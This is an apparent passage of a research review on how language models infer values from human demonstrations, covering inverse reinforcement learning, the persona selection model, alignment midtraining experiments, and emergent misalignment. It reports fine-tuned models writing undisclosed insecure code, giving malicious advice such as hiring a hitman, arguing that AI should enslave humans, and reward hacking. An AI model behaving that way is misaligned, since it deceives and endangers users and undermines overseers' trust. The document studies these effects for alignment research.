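So far, the demonstrator has pursued some goal reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is whatever turns the person's goals into behaviour, including all their biases and errors. The only requirement is that the pair produce the observed behaviour π:

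p(R) = π

This rules out very little, since for any reward at all there is some planner that turns it into π. Armstrong and Mindermann list three absurd pairs that always fit:

- The person has no goals, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants only to take exactly the actions in π, and the planner takes whatever brings the most immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and the planner always takes whatever brings the least.

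Every sensible pairing of values and competence has an opposite that fits the observed work equally well. The reporting engineer might wish users well and act on it competently, or wish them harm and be so bad at it that every attempt helps.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The opposite pair takes hardly more code than the original, because it only reverses two signs. The absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit, since a short program can build each of them from π. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include their biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do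 not prove it. The result about opposite pairs doesn't depend on that claim, but it assumes a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy.

Watching the person in more situations may not help either, because a planner can be perverse in all of them. An assumption about rationality does help. If the learner takes engineers to be at least roughly competent at getting what they want, it can rule out the incompetent saboteur. People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Their result means that a learner's conclusions about values depend partly on its assumptions about people, and that it can't check all of those assumptions against the records. It isn't a reason to expect learners to mistake kind engineers for malicious ones.

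These assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose an engineer cares about users but is bad at spotting faults in database code. A learning algorithm that assumes mistakes are random could infer that the engineer cares about users except when database faults affect them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models of choice before the inferred reward is wrong. But to apply these results, a developer needs to know what kinds of mistakes the engineer makes.

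### Rules inferred from what people avoid

Inferring values from observed work is easier if the developer already knows some of them. For example, if the developer can safely assume that engineers want to finish their tickets quickly, then something else must be holding them back whenever they pass up a shortcut.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea. They take the reward as given and look for constraints, meaning situations or actions that the demonstrator has to avoid. A constraint C removes every course of action that breaks it and makes the remaining ones more likely. If none of N recorded courses breaks C, the probability of the records is

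P(records | C) = exp(R(ζ₁)) × … × exp(R(ζ_N)) / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) adds up exp(R) over only the courses that C allows. If any record breaks C, the probability is zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most behaviour expected from someone who only wanted the reward, without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

Observed work gives strong evidence of a scruple only where ignoring it would have benefited the worker. Suppose an engineer who cared only about speed would skip a colleague's review on 60% of tickets. The probability that this engineer would get a review on ten tickets in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. An engineer with a rule against skipping reviews would be certain to get all ten, so ten reviewed tickets favour the rule by about 9,500 to 1. Deleting the team's backups, however, saves no time, and the engineer who cared only about speed would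 do it on perhaps 1 ticket in 1,000. Ten tickets without a deletion therefore favour a rule against deleting backups by only 1.01 to 1.

In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's method missed a real ban on one diagonal move because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have made that move even if it were allowed. They also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method had learned from earlier walks how people cross the empty space. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three clear patches of floor as off limits.

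The method rules out a constraint after a single violation, which is a serious drawback for learning values. The reporting engineer left 5 of 50 stray faults unreported, so the method could not learn the rule "report every stray fault" from those records, even though the engineer mostly follows it. Scobee and Sastry hope to relax the requirement that a constraint never be violated. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach in another way, to actions with uncertain outcomes, and estimates the demonstrator's risk tolerance along with the constraints.

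The method also treats prohibitions and inabilities alike, as constraints. In one of Scobee and Sastry's examples, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 metres per second squared because of its engine. Similarly, an engineer who never opens the payroll files may respect colleagues' privacy or may just not have the password. The difference would show only if someone gave the engineer the password.

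### Weighing one value against another

Many choices at work are trade-offs that no fixed rule can settle. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use two steps to try to learn how a person makes these trade-offs. They first learn what each value means in a given setting, from experts who compare options on that value alone. Then they learn from the person's choices how much weight that person gives to each value.

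Their running example has two routes and two values, efficiency and sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The traveller takes the slower motorway, although efficiency matters more to them. A learner that saw this choice could conclude only that the traveller gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, since at a higher ratio they would have taken the city route. Seeing more choices, between routes with other trade-offs, would narrow the range.

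This is closer to what people usually mean by a value than a reward for one task is, because the same weights could apply to many decisions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also include the chance of detection and punishment in their model of the environment, so a learner with data on how closely the manager reads tickets could allow for that when estimating how much the engineer cares.

However, the method assumes that someone can list the relevant values in advance, that everyone understands them in roughly the same way, and that people choose rationally by adding up weighted scores. If the list includes candour and speed but not pleasing the manager, and the model of the environment also omits the manager, the learner will probably attribute the manager-pleaser's notes to candour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing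 routes, but not yet on people whose reasons are unknown.

In *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, Yuan (2026) objects to describing experts by their choices and rewards. Yuan argues that experts interpret a situation in light of commitments that often conflict, such as efficiency and craftsmanship, and that their values are the settled ways they have come to resolve such conflicts. Yuan writes an action as A = h(g(f(C, I))), where C is the circumstances and I the expert's commitments. The function f produces the conflict, g the values that settle it, and h the action. Given the same deadline, one engineer might see a stray fault as a distraction while another sees it as unfinished work.

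This is a plausible description of professional judgement, but it makes values harder to infer from behaviour, because each extra hidden stage gives a learner more ways to explain the same action. The framework is also conceptual and does not specify f, g or h. Yuan's argument is more useful as a guide to what to record, since a finished ticket doesn't show how the engineer understood the problem or what they gave up to write the note.

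### A norm from a single action

Young children need far less evidence than any of these methods. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the second, an adult pulled junk out of a rubbish bag, looked at it in amusement and did something arbitrary with it, such as using a branch to drag a piece of bark across the table. A puppet that had been asleep then got the same result in a different way. The researchers recorded whether the child objected, for example by saying that this was the wrong way to do it.

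Each child saw four such scenes. When the adult had shown the action to the child directly, children objected in 0.94 of the four scenes on average. When they had seen a stranger do it on purpose, the figure was 0.81, not significantly different. When the stranger seemed to do it by accident, it was 0.19. The first experiment, which used objects from the adult's own bag, found the same pattern at somewhat higher rates.

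There was no norm to discover, since the adult appeared to be making the action up on the spot. A single deliberate action is about as likely if the adult just felt like doing it as if everyone does it that way, so it was little evidence of a norm, and the children must already have been inclined to see one. Schmidt and colleagues describe this inclination as a tendency to go from "is" to "ought". The children did use the evidence to some extent, because they rarely objected after an accident.

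Children didn't object in most scenes, though this may partly reflect shyness. Schmidt and colleagues think children see a norm in a deliberate action only when it seems to have no purpose beyond itself. Most of what an engineer does on a ticket has an obvious purpose, but a note about an unrelated fault doesn't help the repair, so a learner with similar expectations might see writing such notes as the proper way to work.

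A language model given an engineer's tickets also has expectations about people's motives from pretraining. If it associates unrequested notes more with honest people than with nervous ones, it may attribute the notes to honesty, even though the tickets fit both explanations equally well.

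## The characters and attitudes that pretraining supplies

A language model learns about people from its pretraining text, which includes bug reports, code with comments, letters between lawyers and clients, and forum arguments about whether somebody behaved decently. Much of this text records people at work, often with other people's opinions of how they did it. A good guess about who is writing helps the model predict what comes next, so it learns to imitate many different writers.

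A persona is a character with coherent traits that a model can take on when it writes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed when it had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference. She doesn't know that he wants the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this plausibly, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

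### Choosing among characters

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that a chat assistant is one of these characters. Pretraining gives the model a range of guesses about what the assistant is like, perhaps helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then acts as evidence. Each example raises the probability of characters who would have responded that way and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't. They put this in words, but it amounts to the formula

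P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, c)

Here c is a character, and D is a set of n demonstrations, each with a prompt x and a response y. P(c) is the character's prior probability, before the demonstrations. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each character's value by the total over all characters gives probabilities that add up to 1.

This is Bayes' rule again. Unlike the observer in inverse reinforcement learning, though, the model goes on to write as the characters it finds probable, so what it infers about the engineer changes its own behaviour. Its chance of giving response y to a new prompt x is an average over characters:

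P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, c) × P(c | D)

Suppose the model has three possible characters when it trains on the reporting engineer's tickets. The table gives invented probabilities for each, including the chance that the character would warn a tenant about a harmful lease clause.

| Character | Prior | Reports a stray fault | Warns the tenant | Probability after three notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious professional | 30% | 90% | 80% | 74.8% |
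| Checklist follower | 10% | 90% | 20% | 24.9% |
| Indifferent worker | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |

Before training, the model would warn the tenant 32% of the time. After three notes, it would do so 65% of the time, although none of the tickets mentions a lease. After three stray faults that the silent engineer left unreported, it would do so only 10% of the time. The behaviour cloning loss gave no particular reason to expect transfer beyond the task, but this account does, because the characters the model learned in pretraining already connect behaviour on tickets with behaviour on leases.

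The size of the effect depends on the priors. If the professional started at 10% and the checklist follower at 30%, the same three notes would raise the chance of a warning only from 20% to 35%. As with the engineer who wants to please a manager, more notes wouldn't help distinguish between the two characters, so the ratio of their probabilities would stay the same as it was after pretraining.

The formula leaves out how strongly each training step changes the model, and it covers only characters the model can already write as. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training also teaches new skills, such as the syntax for calling a tool. They also don't claim that the assistant is a single consistent character, since earlier parts of a conversation can change which character the model takes on.

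### Evidence and objections

Studying models' internal activity gives some support to the idea that post-training selects and adjusts characters that already exist. A persona vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to a trait, and pushing the activity along it strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions for four traits within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model. They remained largely effective for steering the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase the directions.

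The account also applies to ordinary training choices. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it doesn't know them. Marks and colleagues expect this to favour characters who are willing to lie, so they recommend training it to say that it can't disclose them. They report no experiment on this case.

One of their own observations counts against the strictest version, in which a fine-tuned model still just predicts text and has only gained evidence about who the assistant is. The assistant's preferences affected text that the model was supposed to write as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was about to toss a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and a harmful one that it dislikes. It gave heads, which meant the preferred task, a probability of 88%, and tails 1%. Over many variants, the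 pretrained version was typically near 50%.

A more general objection is that the account explains results after the fact. One reader, commenting on a forum post of *the persona selection model*, gave the example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it harmful in other contexts. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from programmers who are careless, not malicious, so people would also have counted it as support for the account if the model had stayed harmless. One of the article's writers replied that the insecure code in that experiment looked too blatant to be accidental, and that the test is whether harmful behaviour increased from the original model's level.

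In the formula, a few examples can outweigh the rarity of malicious programmers. Suppose there are 99 careless programmers for every malicious one, but a malicious programmer is twice as likely as a careless one to write each example. Seven examples then multiply the odds of malice by 2⁷, or 128, which outweighs the initial 99 to 1. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which character better explains the examples, and neither side measured that separately from the outcome.

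Researchers have begun to look for patterns that would predict how a fine-tuned persona generalizes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a persona appears on prompts like those in training with how often it appears on other prompts. When training could change the whole model, the two rates often fell on a straight line after a standard transformation stretched both scales near 0% and 100%. But the slope depended on which part of the model changed. For an unsafe persona, training only early layers gave a steeper line than training only later ones. The formula has no term for layers, so it can't account for this difference.

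An assistant can also behave in a way that none of its characters intends. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a character who lies, or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. Users would be misled either way, but in the second case no character would have become dishonest. Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning could give models goals that don't belong to any character, although they did not find their account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

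### Attitudes in stories about people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant takes on attitudes from human characters in stories. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another, either with a spreadsheet or through a difficult time. The helper gave good advice in both kinds of story. In one version, the helper's body language, such as fingers pausing over the keys, suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. In another, it suggested enjoyment. The researchers removed stories that stated the preference outright.

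They then asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time after the first version and 66% after the second, compared with 43% after stories with neutral narration. The difference extended to tasks that the stories never covered. Given a choice between logic puzzles and finding comforting films or books, the model chose the puzzles 32% of the time after the first version and 61% after the second.

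This is close to the paired comparison that the two engineers call for, since the helpers did equally competent work and differed only in attitude. However, the narration described their attitude, and tickets have no such narration. The novels, memoirs and forum posts in pretraining data resemble these narrated accounts more than tickets do.

The result doesn't fit the persona selection model neatly, because the assistant was telling a story on request, and a writer who likes spreadsheets can still write about a character who hates them. The character's resemblance to the assistant seems to matter instead. When the stories contained helpful characters with one odd habit and dismissive characters with another, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. *Story Imprinting* suggests that a learned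 pattern carries over to situations that the model represents similarly, whoever the character is.

If this also happens in pretraining, the behavior of polite, knowledgeable advisers in ordinary text could influence an assistant more than that of rude ones. But the stories were artificial, and mixing them with ordinary pretraining text made the effect much weaker in a model without post-training.

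### Two motives that fit the same work

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, directly tested whether earlier training on documents can settle what demonstrations leave open. Midtraining is further training on selected documents, after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. They invented a world of trading ships in which a dispatcher chooses one of five ships for each voyage. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another copy on as many tokens about dispatchers who maximize profit.

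Both copies then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Since either motive could explain the demonstrations, they taught both copies the task, while the documents determined what each copy did when the motives conflicted.

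The documents' influence was easily weakened. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time and the second chose profit 46% of the time. Under the formula, the ambiguous demonstrations multiply both characters' probabilities by the same amount, so a few revealing examples can outweigh everything the model read before.

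But the first copy still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as it had without the conflicting examples. If training had simply replaced one character with another, the copy's opinions should have changed along with its choices. Similarly, a model could praise the reporting of stray faults and then close its own tickets without noting any.

The researchers also tested whether documents could teach rules that no later demonstration showed. In this test, the demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of this modest gain came from examples of the two rules in the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions.

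### Documents about how AI systems behave

An assistant usually learns early on that it is an AI system, so how pretraining text portrays such systems could affect which character it adopts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. One version used ordinary web text, and another used text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more used ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and always chose well in one version and badly in the other.

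In each of the test's 4,174 questions, the model chose between a good action and a bad one, such as reporting a flaw in its own behaviour or hiding it. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before post-training.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
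|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect extended to the textbook questions. It also persisted after supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred and rejected answers. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. Adding about 500 million tokens of good documents at the end of pretraining gave nearly the same result after post-training as adding ten times as many throughout.

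Good documents did not protect the models against later training on bad advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, and none did consistently better than the others. In terms of the formula, the documents lower a harmful character's probability before fine-tuning, and each piece of bad advice then raises it.

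A few months later, OpenAI tried the same documents on a stronger model. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about bad behaviour, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, but no safety training.

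The three versions ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but their scores were closer together. The versions with good and bad documents scored about the same on five of the seven conversation tests. On the other two, the version with bad documents did better on concern for human well-being, and the version with good documents did better in a scenario that gave the model a reason to blackmail someone. The average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating.

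Both versions trained on the documents did at least as well in conversation as the one trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI misconduct may help by drawing the model's attention to the subject, however the stories end.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Tice and colleagues measured only written choices between two actions, and OpenAI found the same pattern on those questions. OpenAI also found evidence that the effect doesn't extend to very different situations, at least in its model.

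The later training also differed, because Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may weaken what a model learns from documents. Baines and colleagues found this effect in their shipping world, using Gemma 4, a model that can reason before it answers. When the model answered without reasoning, documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34% after supervised demonstrations but by only 8% after reinforcement learning. When it did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the most profitable ship.

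The difference between OpenAI's results and those of Tice and colleagues probably comes mostly from reinforcement learning and from how far the tests were from the situations in the documents, since both mattered within OpenAI's own experiment. The gap between good and bad documents closed as the tests moved away from those situations, and on the more distant tests, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did. The amount of text is a weaker explanation. OpenAI used far fewer tokens than Tice and colleagues' main experiment, but not many fewer than the 500 million that worked when Tice and colleagues added them late, though a more capable model might need more. OpenAI's versions also made good choices much more often to begin with, which left less room for the documents to help on those questions.

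### What task training leaves of earlier values

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it good behaviour, so it matters whether ordinary task demonstrations undo that behaviour. Tice and colleagues continued training their finished models on 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The models chose bad actions about as often as before, and the differences between versions remained.

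Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, compared two kinds of task data. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 artificial texts about compassion for animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that training on documents like these should generalize better than training on questions and answers with similar content, because the model has to extract general concepts from the documents. Seawell and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 5,000 examples of general help, such as brainstorming and answering factual questions, and another on 5,000 coding examples.

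Each model then answered 30 questions in English, three times each, and another model graded the answers for compassion. One question came from a farmer whose land was overrun by wild horses. The model trained on general help covered culling, permits and the cost per head. The coding model also discussed culling, but raised the ethical difficulties and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

The original model scored 60.2% on average. General help reduced this to 35.7%, while the coding copy scored 65.2%. Seawell and colleagues report the size of each change as

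d = average drop per question / standard deviation of the drops

For general help, d was 1.12, a large and consistent fall. For coding, it was −0.19, a small rise that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for coding runs from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 5, so the data rule out a large loss but not a small one.

The persona selection model offers one explanation. If the helpful answers keep to the question and never raise an ethical concern that nobody asked about, they favour characters who wouldn't raise one about animals either. Code gives little evidence of whether a character would raise such concerns, because programmers write much the same function whether or not they care about animals. Seawell and colleagues prefer to explain the result by interference between general helpfulness and moral judgement, which they suggest rely on overlapping parts of the model,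 but they did not measure the overlap.

Loss of ability could also explain part of the result. The benchmark's control questions, which do not measure compassion, showed a similar pattern, with 56% for the original model, 22% after general help and 78% after coding. The general-help data also contained errors and poorly written answers. With only two kinds of data, the experiment can't show whether general help is unusually damaging or coding is unusually harmless.

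Coding did not preserve compassion under reinforcement learning. Another copy, trained this way on coding, scored 30.3%, about half the original score (d = 0.90), and one trained on general help scored 15.4%. The two copies had different reward models (programs that score a model's attempts), so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Both scores fell significantly, even though the coding copy's reward model was meant to judge code and nothing obvious would make it penalize concern for animals.

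None of this shows that the people who wrote the helpful answers cared less about animals than the programmers did. The two groups were doing different work, and one kind of work gave people fewer chances to reveal what they cared about. To separate the writer's effect from the task's, an experimenter would need two sets of equally good answers to the same questions, written by groups that differ in their concern for animals.

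## How flawed work can change a model's whole character

The clearest evidence that training on one task can change a model's behavior on unrelated ones comes from training models on flawed work. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, although the fine-tuning examples contained only code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

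### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and its follow-ups. The training set paired 6,000 coding requests with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but also lets every user of the computer change it. A developer who checked only whether the function copied the file would have accepted this answer.

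After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for alignment and coherence. About 20% of the answers were coherent but misaligned, compared with none before training. For example, when a user was fed up with their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers had selected these eight questions, and the rate was only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

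The rate also differed between models. It was close to zero in the weaker OpenAI models and about 50% in GPT-4.1. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, insecure code had this effect only on versions specialised for programming.

A weaker tendency to refuse does not explain the result. Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests. The effect does not depend on undoing earlier safety training either, because it also appeared when the starting model had only been pretrained. The resulting model answered every question with code, though, which made its answers harder to judge.

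### The same code for a good reason

Training GPT-4o on secure code for the same requests did not make it misaligned. Neither did training it on the same insecure code with the requests changed to ask for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intention, and not just the code it writes, causes the misalignment.

Giving someone vulnerable code without telling them about the flaws wrongs them, but giving the same code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful. Under the persona formula, the teaching examples don't favour malice, because a decent programmer is about as likely as a malicious one to write insecure code on request. A developer who inspected only the answers could not have told the two training sets apart.

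Another possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o would probably have written insecure code for a teacher before any fine-tuning, so the teaching examples may have changed it less.

The control has also given mixed results in other models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they worded the questions like requests for class materials, the rate was 7.1%, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, the teaching examples led to misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases, while plain insecure code did so in 1.8% to 5.2%. The apparent intention behind the code clearly mattered in GPT-4o, but a stated good reason does not prevent misalignment in every model.

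### Bad advice and a "toxic persona"

The effect also occurs outside programming. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car repair, and then wrote wrong answers to them. Another copy of GPT-4o, trained on the wrong answers about cars, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtle errors, which a reviewer would be more likely to miss, had a slightly larger effect than blatant ones.

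Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for what had changed inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they took 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad examples. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misaligned.

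One of the most effective features normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment, which shows that the feature helps cause the behaviour. However, several other effective features respond to sarcasm, and different training sets activated different mixtures of features, so "persona" may be a loose name for a range of characters and tones.

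Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In one model, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad examples. Features chosen at random almost never had this effect, but only about a fifth of those the researchers picked by their descriptions did, so a sinister description is a poor guide to what a feature does.

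A model can become misaligned without copying bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned too, and a version without safety training mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the training may draw on a representation of misalignment that the model already has.

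The effect was also easy to suppress, at least on the standard test. In mixtures of good and bad examples, some misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed almost all misaligned answers from the insecure-code model. Correct health advice removed nearly as many, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure examples did.

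### Why the lesson spreads

A model trained to write insecure code also becomes harmful in other areas, although in principle it could stay harmless there. According to the persona selection model, this happens because the bad answers make a reckless or malicious character more likely, and such a character behaves badly on other subjects too. The persona features support this explanation, as does *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that training a model on an explicit character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training it on wrong answers.

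Another explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. According to earlier work summarised in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a generally misaligned solution reaches a lower loss on narrow bad data than one that misbehaves only in the training field. Being harmful only about medicine may be harder to learn because the model has to recognise medical questions and behave normally on all others. Both explanations could be true, since the easy general solution could be a character the model already knows.

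The model may also infer its role from the circumstances in which it acts. The teaching control is evidence for this, and so is an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating. *Alignment midtraining for animals* recounts that a model trained to reward hack became misaligned, but not if it had first been trained on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. The effect of the cheating therefore depended on whether the model associated it with bad behaviour.

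Nadaf tested whether the broad behaviour depends on something already in the model before fine-tuning or is only a by-product of fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same text through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described them as cautious. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description. The differences for four unrelated fields overlapped far more than chance would explain.

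Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that a representation of the speaker can produce the broad behaviour. The evidence that this representation is necessary is weaker, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data.

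In another test, Nadaf spread a fixed number of bad examples over four fields. This caused more misalignment than the combined effects of training on each field separately would explain. The result makes sense if the examples act as evidence about the speaker, because ignorance of one field is less likely to explain bad advice in four.

### How topic and function affect the spread

Fine-tuned models misbehave more on some kinds of request than on others. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three request topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four functions (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and prepared good and bad answers for all twelve combinations. They fine-tuned a model on the bad answers for one combination and tested it on all twelve.

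Misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new functions. For example, models trained on bad tutoring in one topic gave many more bad answers as tutors in the other topics than models trained on bad critiques did. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do. Prompts also differed in how much harm they allowed. A request to summarise a passage of mathematics, for instance, leaves little room for an answer that is harmful and still makes sense.

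The researchers found the same pattern in a small model they trained from scratch on an artificial language. The "misaligned" answer just followed a different rule for choosing symbols and was no worse in itself than the "aligned" one, so malice can't explain why function mattered more than topic in that experiment. If the pattern holds for ordinary work, what a model learns from repairing software might carry over to repairs in other fields more readily than to summarising a lease.

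Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict where misalignment would appear by looking at the model before fine-tuning. For a new prompt p, they calculated

distance = 1 − cos(h(p), m)

Here h(p) is the original model's internal activity on the prompt, and m is its average activity on the training prompts. When the two point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the fine-tuned model's answers became less harmful as the distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That correlation probably overstates how well the distance predicts the answer to any single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each model's best layer.

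Li and colleagues conclude that these models have not taken on a general evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, the correlation between harm and distance averaged −0.08. But it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so a persona created by a prompt can also behave differently from one request to the next. A model might also learn to play a character only in some contexts.

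The evidence that these models do not all share a single villainous persona is stronger. In a version of OLMo, misalignment from training on insecure code and misalignment from training on bad medical advice were associated with unrelated directions of internal activity. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) makes the related criticism that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be or whether it will explain all of the model's behaviour.

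### Doubts about the measurements

Most of these studies rely on another model to judge answers to a small set of questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

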